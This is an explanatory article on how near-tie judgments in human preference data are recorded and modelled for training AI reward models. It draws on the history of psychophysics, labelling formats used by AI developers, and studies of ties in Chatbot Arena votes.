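# Indifference thresholds and near-tie comparisons in human preference data

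## What is an indifference threshold?

An indifference threshold is the difference in quality below which a person comparing two things reports no preference between them. The idea comes from the psychology of perception, where experimenters have measured since the nineteenth century how much two weights or two lights must differ before an observer can tell which is heavier or brighter. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train language models on human comparisons, many of which are between responses that are almost equally good.

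Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One response reads, "Boil it for ten minutes, then put it in cold water so it stops cooking." The other reads, "Ten minutes. Cool it under the tap afterwards and it will peel more easily." An annotator, a person hired to judge such responses, must pick the better one. Some annotators will prefer the tip about peeling and others the fuller instruction, and the same annotator might choose differently the next morning. Either way, the resulting record looks exactly like that of an easy case, such as one where a response recommended boiling the egg for thirty seconds.

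### From a choice to a training signal

The prompt, the two responses and the label naming the winner make up a preference pair. Developers collect these in large numbers and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for quality. The difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair is the reward gap. To connect scores with choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

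P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score does not change any probability.

Training starts from arbitrary scores and corrects them. For a pair with winner W and loser L, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

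loss = −log σ(r(W) − r(L))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner's score is 2 higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower. When many annotators label the same pair, the average loss is lowest at the gap where the predicted probability matches their vote split, so a 60 to 40 vote leads to a gap of log(60/40), or about 0.41. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it.

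The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats this step as a control problem and derives direct preference optimisation (DPO) from its solution. DPO trains the language model on preference pairs with no separate reward model. In the solution, the probability of a response equals its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Turned around, this makes the score of a response equal to β times the log of how much more probable training has made it, plus a constant that is the same for every response to that prompt. The constant cancels in the gap, which leaves

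loss = −log σ( β log(π(W)/π₀(W)) − β log(π(L)/π₀(L)) )

with π for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser, the implied gap is 0.14. DPO therefore carries over the Bradley–Terry assumption that every comparison has a winner and a loser, although other models add a tie as an explicit third outcome.

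### The just-noticeable difference

The anatomist Ernst Weber had people compare two weights or two drawn lines at a time. The smallest increase they noticed, called the just-noticeable difference, was a roughly constant fraction of the starting amount. This pattern is now known as Weber's law. Someone who can only just tell 105 grams from 100 will need about 210 grams to notice a change from 200.

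*Introduction to Elemente der Psychophysik* (Wozniak, 1999) recounts how Gustav Fechner adopted Weber's notion of the just-noticeable difference as the unit for measuring sensation. If all just-noticeable differences are equal, the strength of a sensation is the number of such steps above zero, and Weber's law then implies that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. *The Fechnerian Idea* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011) disputes part of this history, pointing out that neither of Fechner's two derivations of the logarithmic law uses just-noticeable differences. The better-known derivation, published in his *Elements of Psychophysics* in 1860, starts from a smooth equation relating a tiny increase in sensation to the relative increase in the stimulus.

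Fechner's experiments had the same form as the egg example. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes one method, which he called the method of right and wrong cases. A subject lifted two weights, P and P + D, and judged which seemed heavier. The result was r/n, the fraction of right answers in n trials. Plotting that fraction against D gives the psychometric function. It starts at 50%, where the weights are equal and the subject can only guess, and climbs towards 100%.

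Cattell and Fullerton, in *The Psychophysics of Movement*, give figures for weights of about 100 grams. Averaged over nine observers, a difference of 6.2 grams produced 75% right answers. On a normal curve, 99% would have taken about 21 grams, while a difference of 3 grams would give about 63% and 1 gram about 54%. So a one-gram difference still makes a right answer slightly more likely than a wrong one, even though the observer would probably insist that the weights were the same.

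Fechner believed in a true threshold, a range of differences too small to enter consciousness. If there were one, the curve would have a flat stretch where observers were wrong as often as right. Peirce and Jastrow's *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885) reported a search for such a threshold. Using an apparatus built from a post-office scale, they pressed on a fingertip with a base weight of one kilogram and added or removed an extra 5 to 60 grams. Shuffled cards determined the order, and the subject had to say whether the pressure had first risen or first fallen. The errors followed the probability curve as far down as Peirce and Jastrow could trace them, and they dismissed the threshold as a "false notion". They were the only subjects, and in the later runs Jastrow had begun counting the trials and answering accordingly, so the fit is less reliable than it looks. Still, the experiment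 should have revealed a flat stretch of any appreciable width, and it found none.

If the curve has no flat stretch, someone has to choose the point at which a difference counts as noticeable. Peirce and Jastrow proposed the difference that an observer judges correctly 75% of the time, and Cattell and Fullerton also found that mark the most convenient. Convenience is the only reason to prefer it. It lies midway between guessing and certainty, and an experimenter can estimate it from a moderate number of trials, whereas near 100% a single error shifts the result. Dzhafarov and Colonius note that Fechner's formal definition put the mark at 100%, while his analysis of lifted weights assumed that Weber's law would hold at any level above 50%. In *On Errors of Observation*, a paper read in 1892, Cattell called it "entirely arbitrary" to pick out one difference as just noticeable.

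### From weights to attitudes

Thurstone extended the study of perception to preference while teaching the classical methods at the University of Chicago. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalls finding lifted weights dull, so he instead asked his students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious. He then spent months looking for a theory to fit the resulting table of proportions.

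The theory appeared in 1927. According to Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, each item produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and a judge prefers whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. The just-noticeable difference exists, on this view, only because people give different answers about the same pair on different occasions. Let S(A) and S(B) be the average impressions, s(A) and s(B) their spreads, and c the correlation between their fluctuations. Then

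S(A) − S(B) = z √( s(A)² + s(B)² − 2c·s(A)·s(B) )

where z translates the share of judges choosing A into standard deviations on a normal curve: 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75%. In the simplest of Thurstone's five cases the spreads are equal and the fluctuations independent, and the difference is 1.41 × z in units of the common spread. A 75% majority thus puts two items 0.95 units apart. Replacing the normal curve with the logistic one turns this case into the Bradley–Terry model, and after rescaling the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point.

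In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone tested the simple case in what he considered a severe test. He gave 239 undergraduates all 210 pairings of 21 nationalities and races. If they found a pair nearly tied, they were told to "simply underline one of them anyway". He explained that if two groups were about equally well liked, each would be underlined about equally often. He computed one scale value for each group from the votes, then used those 21 values to recompute the proportions for all 210 pairs. The recomputed proportions differed from the observed ones by an average of 3 percentage points. Proportions for pairs he had included twice differed by 2 points between their first and second appearance, so little of the error was due to the theory.

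Reward models and Thurstone's attitude surveys both infer preferences from forced choices, though a reward model uses a neural network where Thurstone used a printed form and a table of the normal curve. In experiments with weights, the experimenter can use a scale to find out which weight is heavier, so the psychometric function measures accuracy. Preferences between two nationalities, or between two answers about eggs, can't be checked this way, so the only evidence of a difference is the votes that the difference is supposed to explain.

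### A curve without a step

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the following figures, where the better response is the one with the higher true score. The last column uses a rule of thumb from *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026). It takes about 2.63/δ² independent judgments to distinguish a real preference from an even split with 90% probability at the usual 5% significance level, where δ is the distance from one half of the true share of judgments favoring the better response.

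| Reward gap | Share choosing the better response | Judgments needed to detect the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 4,200 |
| 0.4 | 60% | about 270 |
| 1.1 | 75% | about 42 |
| 2 | 88% | about 18 |

The Bradley–Terry model has no indifference threshold. If the peeling tip makes the second egg response better by 0.1, then 525 out of 1,000 annotators will choose it, and the share rises as the gap widens, with no jump between there and an 88% majority. The logistic curve is steepest at a gap of zero, where each extra tenth of a point moves about 2.5% of the votes. A threshold would make it flat there. Some other models do include a threshold. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes Duncan Luce's 1956 rule, which ranks one item above another only when its value is higher by more than a fixed amount. This kind of ordering is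 called a semiorder.

Any indifference threshold that a developer derives from a reward model is therefore a convention. A cut-off at a gap of 1.1 uses the 75% mark from psychophysics, which is no better justified here than it was there. Lee calls a comparison a near-tie when the observed share lies within some distance of 50%, openly treats that distance as a free setting, and reports results for several values of it.

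### Three meanings of "near-tie"

The word covers three different states of affairs, and they need not occur together.

A pair can be a near-tie because judges choose almost at random. Detecting this takes repeated judgments. One label is never enough, and fifty may not be. In an example from Lee, annotators prefer one model's answers to another's in 56% of 50 trial judgments, and confirming a lead of that size would take about 731 judgments. Stopping earlier without a clear result shows only that there were too few judgments, not that the models are equally good.

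Near-random choice can also come from noise, so it doesn't establish how large the difference is. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example of three specimens whose impressions have unequal spreads. One gap is two-thirds the size of the other, yet judges pick the better specimen 71% of the time in both comparisons. When the votes come from different people, an even split can also hide strong feelings on both sides. In the nationality study, the worst misfit, 6 points on average, was for the group that Thurstone suspected divided the students into two camps.

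"Near-tie" can also mean that the judge reports no preference. Peirce and Jastrow recorded this separately, on a confidence scale that started at zero, meaning that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all. Peirce gave a zero in 706 of 1,125 trials, and he was right in 62% of those. Cattell describes a similar result from 3,000 trials with lifted weights. Observers were in doubt in 23% of the trials, and when made to guess, they chose correctly 62.5% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, that rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.5. A judge can therefore sincerely report no preference and still consistently favor one option across repeated choices, at least when the difference is physical.

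Such reports also depend on how sure a judge wants to be before saying there is a difference. When Cattell and Fullerton asked an observer to make arm movements just noticeably longer than 500 millimetres, the average excess was 60.1 millimetres in one group of a hundred trials and 21.5 in another. The scatter of the movements hardly changed, at 9.8 and 8.9 millimetres, so the observer's control was about the same in both groups and only the idea of what counted as noticeable had changed.

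The remaining possibility is that the two responses are equal in value. Equality in this sense is a property of the responses, and judges can miss a real difference or perceive one that doesn't exist. A panel of laypeople may split evenly between two answers about a drug dose even though one of them is dangerous. Nearly all of Cattell and Fullerton's observers tended to judge the second of two weights heavier, by as much as 6.8 grams in the worst case. A bias of that size would lead an observer to call the second of two identical weights heavier about three times in four, the rate conventionally used to define a just-noticeable difference.

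Two responses can also be equal in value without looking alike. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) gives the example of two images, one degraded by noise and the other by blur. They are visibly different, but the experimenter wants to know which is closer to a perfect picture, and they may be equally close. The guide therefore uses the term "just-objectionable differences" for such data instead of "just-noticeable differences". The two egg responses are a similar case, since no annotator would mistake one for the other.

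How a developer should handle a near-tie depends on which of these meanings applies. If choices are near-random, the developer should collect more judgments of the same pair. If annotators have no preference, that is itself an answer, and a forced choice discards it. Equal value would justify training the reward model towards a gap of zero, but the developer needs some standard of quality besides the votes to establish that the responses are equally good.

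## How do annotators record a near-tie?

An annotator who has no preference between the two egg responses can say so only if the labelling form offers that option. Some forms don't, and some developers delete no-preference answers before training. The same near-tie can therefore appear in the training data as an ordinary win, as half a win for each response, or not at all.

Near-ties also become more common as models improve. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of language models, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply over successive batches because the models supplying the responses were improving.

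### Five labelling formats

| Format | What an annotator with no preference does | What the developer stores |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one response anyway | A win that looks like any other |
| Tie option | Selects "tie" | A tie label |
| "Both good" and "both bad" | Selects whichever fits | A tie label with a verdict on overall quality |
| Graded strength | Picks a response at the weakest strength | A win with a low strength label |
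| Skipping | Moves on to the next pair | Nothing, or a note that the annotator skipped |

In a forced choice, the annotator must pick a winner. A tie label is an explicit judgment that neither response is better, and a strength label grades how much better one response is. Some strength scales have a midpoint, which serves as a tie option.

Splitting the tie option into "both good" and "both bad" distinguishes a pair of sound egg recipes from a pair that both recommend cooking the egg for thirty seconds. A Bradley–Terry reward model cannot use that information, because both kinds of tie train it to give the two responses equal scores, whether those scores are high or low. To use a "both bad" verdict, a developer has to act outside the comparison, for example by removing the pair or commissioning a better response.

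Skipping a near-tie loses more information than any other way of recording it. If annotators skip hard pairs, the remaining pairs make the models' responses look more different in quality than they are. A skip is also ambiguous, since the responses might be equally good, the topic unfamiliar, or both responses too long to read.

### Ties as half a vote each way

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential early system that let annotators distinguish a tie from a failure to judge. The system trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on contractors' comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to pick the better clip, the up arrow to record a tie, and the down arrow for "can't tell". The system stored a tie as a target of one half for each clip and left "can't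 tell" comparisons out of the database.

The instructions for one task, balancing a pendulum, illustrate the difference. They told contractors to expect many ties when the pendulum had fallen over in both clips, and many "can't tells" when it was off the side of the screen. In the first case a contractor could see that both clips were equally bad, and in the second there was nothing to judge. But contractors were also told to press the tie button whenever two clips looked about the same to them, so the database did not distinguish clips of equal value from clips whose difference the contractor had missed.

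For some tasks the instructions also included tie-breakers. Contractors judging a hopping robot first compared how far it moved to the right in each clip. If the distances were roughly equal, they compared how high it was. A rule like this leads contractors to record many near-ties as wins instead of ties. These wins are consistent across contractors because they all follow the same rule.

With a target of one half for each side, the training loss for a gap g becomes

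loss = −½ log σ(g) − ½ log σ(−g)

The average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero, and it rises to 1.13 when the gap is 2 in either direction. Two contractors who chose opposite winners would produce the same average loss, so this method does not distinguish their disagreement from one person's verdict of "equal".

Christiano and colleagues also ran tests in which a program replaced the contractors and chose whichever clip earned more points. In games where points are rare, both clips often earned none, and the program recorded a tie. They report that these ties still gave the reward model significant information, as long as they were not too common. Because the program could read the score, its ties were exact, whereas clips that a contractor labeled as tied may not have been exactly equal.

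### Near-ties as ordinary wins

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had labelers rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary of a Reddit post was better than another. The training loss used only which summary the labeler preferred, so a hesitant choice counted as much as a confident one.

The team measured agreement only on comparisons where neither person expressed indifference. Even then, two researchers agreed only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, where coin-flipping would give 50%. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the earlier disagreement may have come from details that one person had missed, although people who discuss a choice may also defer to each other.

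The team considered dropping the hesitant labels. Because some people claim confidence more readily than others, it calculated a separate confidence cut-off for each labeler, above which that person's choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time. Labels below the cut-off improved the reward model less, but training with them still worked better than training without them. This fits the older finding that observers who report no confidence are right more often than chance. It also means that some near-ties in this data carried a usable signal about which summary was better.

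Repeated labels would have helped to identify the others. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually bought only one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

### Near-ties as missing data

Other developers ask annotators how strongly they prefer a reply and use the answers to decide which comparisons to delete. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an interface built by Anthropic in which crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose one of two replies to continue the conversation. They also indicated how strongly they preferred it. The team dropped every comparison at the weakest strength and weighted the rest equally, so its data contained no ties.

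Meta took a similar approach with its next family of models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators rated the strength of each preference on four levels, from "significantly better" down to "marginally better". The developers used pairs from the top two levels for reward modeling and DPO, and discarded pairs with similar responses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, call this kind of selection wasteful because the developer has already paid for the judgments.

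Deleting weak preferences also changes which pairs remain. If 50 annotators strongly prefer the peeling tip and 50 strongly prefer the fuller instruction, the filter keeps all 100 labels, but it removes all of them if the annotators barely care either way. The filtered data therefore includes strong disagreements and omits cases of indifference, although both would have produced an even split.

The filter also limits what a developer can conclude from testing the reward model. Bai and colleagues checked whether the gaps between scores predicted how often the higher-scoring response won, and for a model trained only on helpfulness data, the predictions were very accurate. But the test comparisons had passed through the same filter as the training data, so this result applies only to pairs on which crowdworkers had expressed more than the weakest preference. The test didn't show whether a predicted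 55% chance of winning would be accurate for the pairs they had found closest.

### Ties by averaging

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains ties even though its annotators had no tie option. NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons from specialist annotators, who scored each pair −3, −2 or −1 if the first response was much better, better or slightly better, and 1, 2 or 3 if the second was slightly better, better or much better. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", resembles a "both bad" button, and a single such vote removed the pair.

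NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair and kept the three scores closest to one another. It discarded the pair if those three differed by more than 2, and otherwise rounded their average to the nearest whole number. The dataset lists pairs that came out at 0 as A = B. NVIDIA released these pairs but did not train its reward models on them.

Scores on opposite sides of zero can differ by no more than 2 only if they are −1 and 1. Each of these zeros therefore comes from two annotators who found one response slightly better and a third who found the other slightly better. It records a mild disagreement, even if no annotator thought the responses were equal.

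The rule also misses many cases of real indifference. If three annotators have no preference and pick −1 or 1 by coin toss, all three will match a quarter of the time, and the pair enters training as a slight win. With five such annotators, the rule can't produce a tie, because at least three of them must match and the rule keeps those three. Collecting more judgments therefore makes a near-tie harder to recognise, when it should make it easier.

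Annotators gave weak preferences more often on multilingual prompts than on general, scientific and coding prompts. Scores for multilingual prompts peaked near 0, while scores for the others clustered around −2 and 2. Wang and colleagues suggest that one of the companies that supplied annotators may have trained them to give firmer verdicts. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. If the first explanation is right, a count of near-ties partly reflects how the annotators were trained.

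Some recent protocols include a tie option. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, uses language models as judges. To check the models' labels, the developers asked three doctoral students to mark each pair "Response A Win", "Response B Win" or "Tie". They used the tie option to measure agreement between people and models, so if a student marked a tie and a model picked a winner, that counted as a mismatch.

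### Removing the "can't tell" answer

Perception researchers have studied what happens when observers are no longer allowed to decline to choose. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) recount in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* that Fechner and most early psychophysicists allowed an "undecided" answer. Fechner counted each such answer as half right and half wrong, the same arithmetic that Christiano and colleagues applied to ties. The option fell out of use when signal detection theory arrived, which assumes that an observer compares a noisy impression with a single cut-off and so always has an answer.

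The indecision model uses two cut-offs instead. Let D be the strength of the second impression minus the strength of the first. The observer answers "first" if D is below the lower cut-off, answers "second" if D is above the upper one, and is undecided if D is between them. If the experiment requires a choice, an undecided observer guesses, and the guesses may favor one position.

Suppose the cut-offs are −1.5 and 1.5 and each impression has a standard deviation of 1. For two identical stimuli, about 14% of trials yield a real "first", 14% a real "second", and 71% indecision. If undecided observers guess "second" 70% of the time, 64% of all answers are "second". A Bradley–Terry model would then infer a gap of 0.58 between the stimuli, even though they are identical.

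Guessing also hides real differences. If the second stimulus is stronger by one unit, an observer who always reported the stronger impression would be right in 76% of trials. An equally sensitive observer who tossed a fair coin whenever D fell between the cut-offs would be right in 66%. An experimenter who saw only the forced choices would conclude that the second observer was less sensitive.

Forced choices don't contain enough information to correct this. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana fitted the same data twice, first assuming that observers were sometimes undecided and then assuming that they never were, and got almost identical curves. In one case, two observers compared the lengths of vertical lines with that of a horizontal line. Orientation is known to affect how long a line looks, so a model that ignores it should fit badly. It did fit very badly when observers could answer "undecided".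 When the same observers were forced to choose, the model fitted well, but only if it allowed for hidden indecision, so the data could not show whether the model was wrong.

In 2,000 simulated experiments, allowing a third answer gave more accurate estimates from the same number of trials. However, the simulated observers followed the indecision model, so this advantage depends on real observers behaving the same way.

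Researchers dispute whether they do. *Stuck on a Plateau?* (2018) explains that under the indecision model, the psychometric curve can have a plateau where observers respond at chance, and that biased guessing raises or lowers it. Peirce and Jastrow found no flat stretch, but this doesn't rule out two cut-offs, because noise blurs the plateau. In the example above, the curve would still be 57% as steep as normal at zero difference. Peirce also did better than chance when he reported no confidence, which is harder to reconcile with the model, since pure guesses would have been right only half the time.

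Two later experiments also favor a single cut-off that moves. In *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* (2013), observers judged whether the middle of three blobs sat above or below the line through the other two. Telling them to answer "up" when unsure shifted their response curve sideways without changing its slope, and the shift extended to large, easy differences. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern if the instruction moves the observer's cut-off. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (2019) compared the two models on 19 sets of biased responses, and the single cut-off did better on all but one.

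The two accounts disagree about what an unsure observer does, but both allow response habits to shift the measured curve. Undecided annotators may likewise favor the response in a particular position. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this bias. *Does time ever fly or slow down?* (2014) shows that, under the indecision model, the curves for the two orders separate if there is such a bias and otherwise coincide. Randomising the order cancels the bias on average across many labels, but if a pair has only one label, its recorded winner may still depend on which response came first.

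### Two populations with the same vote

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly what forced choices can reveal without assuming the Bradley–Terry model or any other formula for scores. Suppose two populations of 100 annotators judge the egg responses. In the divided population, 50 people always prefer the peeling tip and 50 always prefer the fuller instruction. In the indifferent population, nobody has a preference, and anyone forced to choose tosses a fair coin.

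| What the developer asks for | Divided population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| One forced choice each | 50 to 50 | About 50 to 50 |
| The same choice again | Nobody switches | About 50 people switch |
| A choice with a tie option | No ties | 100 ties |

The developer should respond differently to a divided population than to an indifferent one. The divided population would benefit from a model that adapts its answers to each user, while the indifferent one would be content with either response. But the developer can't tell them apart from one anonymous forced choice per person, however many people take part.

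To state the result generally, let m be one annotator's lean: the chance that they choose the tip minus the chance that they choose the other response, counting a tie as neither. It runs from −1 to 1. Three quantities describe a population:

- μ is the average lean.
- τ is the variance of the lean across annotators, which measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the probability that an annotator would give some answer other than a winner, if the form allowed it.

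The divided population has μ = 0, τ = 1 and α = 0, and the indifferent one has μ = 0, τ = 0 and α = 1. If undecided annotators toss fair coins, the chance that a forced choice goes to the tip is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so the votes reveal the average lean and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any values from zero upwards that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

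These limits are loosest when the vote is close, so forced choices give the least information about how many annotators are indifferent on near-ties. A 60 to 40 vote has μ = 0.2, so α can be as high as 0.8. In that case, 20 annotators prefer the tip and the other 80 split evenly by coin toss. The same vote could also come from 60 firm supporters and 40 firm opponents. An 88 to 12 vote allows at most 24 indifferent annotators, and a unanimous vote allows none.

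A fair coin is the most favorable assumption about how indifferent annotators choose. If the 100 indifferent annotators instead tend to choose whatever comes first, and the tip always comes first, the vote might be 70 to 30, and the developer would get even the average preference wrong.

### Repeats and abstentions

Asking the same annotator twice identifies τ. Write a choice of the tip as 1 and a choice of the other response as −1, so that the product of two choices is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ. For two different annotators, the average product is μ². For two choices by the same annotator it is μ² + τ, because a lasting preference influences both. Converting the products into rates of disagreement gives

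disagreement between annotators − disagreement within annotators = τ/2

In the divided population, two people picked at random disagree half the time, but each person makes the same choice when asked again, so τ is 1. In the indifferent population, people disagree with each other half the time and with their own earlier choices just as often, so τ is 0.

Repeats alone can't distinguish the indifferent population from a third one, in which each annotator would have a definite preference whenever asked, but one that changes from day to day. In both populations, about 50 annotators would switch on the second occasion. An abstention option separates these cases, because people with a passing preference would still name a winner. The share who decline to choose identifies α directly. However, an abstention option can't separate the third population from the divided one, since neither would abstain,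 so the developer needs both repeats and an abstention option.

The formula for τ assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent given their lasting preference, which would be false if annotators remembered their first answer. If half of 100 indifferent annotators repeated their first answer from memory, only about 25 would switch, and the formula would give τ = 0.5 for a population with no lasting disagreement. Leaving a long gap between the two questions would reduce this error.

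Collecting enough answers is also expensive. Saravanan and colleagues tested a rule that uses estimates of τ and α to choose between averaging out noise, adapting to individual users and asking for more information. In simulations, the rule did little better than chance with only 512 forced choices per pair, but became reliable with up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with an abstention option added. A mathematical guarantee requires far more data. For one pair whose values lie 0.13 from the rule's cut-offs, 95% confidence requires about 570 answers with abstention, 9,100 repeats and 36,000 forced choices. A developer who buys one label per pair can't come close to collecting even the simulated number of answers across a whole dataset, but a small calibration set, which the paper proposes for the repeats, would show how common each kind of near-tie is.

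An abstention option also doesn't show why an annotator abstained. In this analysis, α combines ties, refusals, and pairs that an annotator considers impossible to compare. The separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell" in the 2017 video experiments would distinguish some of these cases if annotators used them as intended and the developer kept both answers.

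## What does a tie vote tell us?

A tie vote is a judgment about two responses, but developers also use it as evidence about the models that wrote them. Much of the data comes from public arenas, websites where a user types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The best known, Chatbot Arena, ranks models by these votes. Two analyses of arena votes seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether ties occur mainly between equally good models.

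### Draws and ratings

Many arena rankings use rating formulas from chess. In the Elo system, each comparison, or battle, changes a model's rating by K(y − E), where y is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is the result that the current ratings predict, and K sets the size of the change. A draw moves unequal ratings closer together. For example, a model rated 100 points above its opponent has an E of 0.64, so it loses 0.14K points in a draw and its opponent gains the same amount.

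*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether draws should have this effect. It used 106,000 battles among 55 text models, 24,000 among 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 among 17 models that interpret images. Draws made up 30–40% of each dataset. The 24,000 may be conversations rather than votes, since *Search Arena* (2025), which describes the web-search data, reports 24,000 conversations but only 12,000 votes.

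The test went through the battles in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. It predicted a draw whenever the two models' expected results were within a set margin of each other. In one run, draws changed the ratings as usual. In another, the test still made predictions for battles that ended in draws but didn't update the ratings after them.

| Rating system | Distinguishing feature | Average relative gain in accuracy from ignoring draws |
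|---|---|---|
| Elo | Changes ratings by a fixed multiple of the surprise | 3.0% |
| Online Bradley–Terry | Treats a draw as a win and a loss at once | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | Tracks how uncertain each rating is | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | Has a built-in margin for draws | 0.5% |

Ignoring draws improved overall accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen battles made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from updating less often. But the gain was small. On the image battles, the Bradley–Terry system's accuracy rose from 46.96% to 47.46%, or one more correct prediction in 200. Always predicting a draw would have been right 30–40% of the time.

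This experiment shows that these systems use draws badly, but draws may still contain information. Suppose model A beats model B in 75% of the battles that have a winner, and 35% of all their battles are draws. If each draw counts as half a win, A's share falls to 66%, and the Bradley–Terry estimate of the gap between the models falls from 1.10 to 0.67. If draws are about as common between unequal models as between equal ones, counting them this way makes every gap look too small.

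Tang and colleagues then looked for what does predict a draw. They had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 text battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts with a subjectivity of 0. If draws normally make up 35% of battles, that is an increase to about 48%. They suggest that almost any model can answer a very easy question, and that models tend to reach the same answer when a question has only one. The egg question is very easy and has only one answer, so a strong model and a weak one will probably both say ten minutes.

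The effect appeared only at the ends of the scales. Prompts of intermediate difficulty or subjectivity produced about the usual number of draws, and the most subjective prompts produced fewer. The difference between the two models' ratings had even less influence. Across all 106,000 text battles, the chance of a draw was almost the same at every difference except the largest tenth, where it fell to roughly 0.89–0.96 times the rate elsewhere.

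### Ties and close votes

Three months later, Lee published a study of how many judgments an evaluation needs and found the opposite pattern. Lee examined pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, meaning votes for a winner. In the median pair, 11.4% of votes were ties. Among pairs whose decisive votes split 60 to 40 or closer, the median was 21.1%. More one-sided pairs tended to have lower tie rates, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the size of the preference.

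Lee's main analysis has just 34 pairs, and only six had votes that close. With 34 pairs, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.29 to −0.77. This interval is itself uncertain, because the tie analysis reports a different spread of preferences from the main one and may have used different pairs. Still, a correlation this strong is hard to reconcile with the nearly flat pattern in the other study.

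### Reconciling the two studies

| | Tang and colleagues | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One battle | One pair of models |
| Measure of closeness | Difference in overall ratings | Vote split between the two models |
| Frequency of ties | 30–40% of battles | 11.4% of votes in the median pair |
| "Both are bad" votes | Probably included | Probably excluded |
| Link between ties and closeness | Almost none | Correlation of −0.575 |

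The difference in units explains part of the contrast. A pair's tie rate averages over hundreds of prompts and users, while a single vote depends heavily on its prompt and user. If tie rates average 13% with a standard deviation of 8 points across pairs, and every pair has the same number of votes, a correlation of −0.575 across pairs corresponds to only about −0.14 across individual votes. Closeness can therefore clearly affect a pair's tie rate but barely help predict whether a single vote will be a tie.

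But noise in single votes can't be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues compared how often draws occurred at different rating gaps, and noise does not by itself shrink a ratio of frequencies. Lee's medians of 21.1% and 11.4% differ by a factor of almost two, which should have been visible among 106,000 battles.

A more likely reason is that the two studies counted different votes. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for a tie and for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million arena votes, of which about 17% were "both are bad". Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, counted both buttons as ties in the same log and found that 35% of votes between unrelated models were ties, so users press the two about equally often. Tang and colleagues describe a single draw option, and their 30–40%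 matches the two buttons combined. Lee doesn't say which votes count as ties, but *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, reports that ties made up 29.4% of an early Chatbot Arena release, so a median of 11.4% suggests that Lee counted only plain ties.

Counting "both are bad" votes as ties would weaken the link between ties and closeness, because two models can both fail whether or not they are evenly matched. If plain ties make up 21% of votes in close pairs and 11% in lopsided ones, and "both are bad" makes up another 17% in each, the totals are 38% and 28%, and the ratio between them falls from 1.9 to less than 1.4.

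The combined draw rate also changes when the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu restricted their analysis to fixed versions of models and found that "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while plain ties did not increase. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Over 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Users had become harder to satisfy, which would have raised a combined draw rate even though the models were no closer than before.

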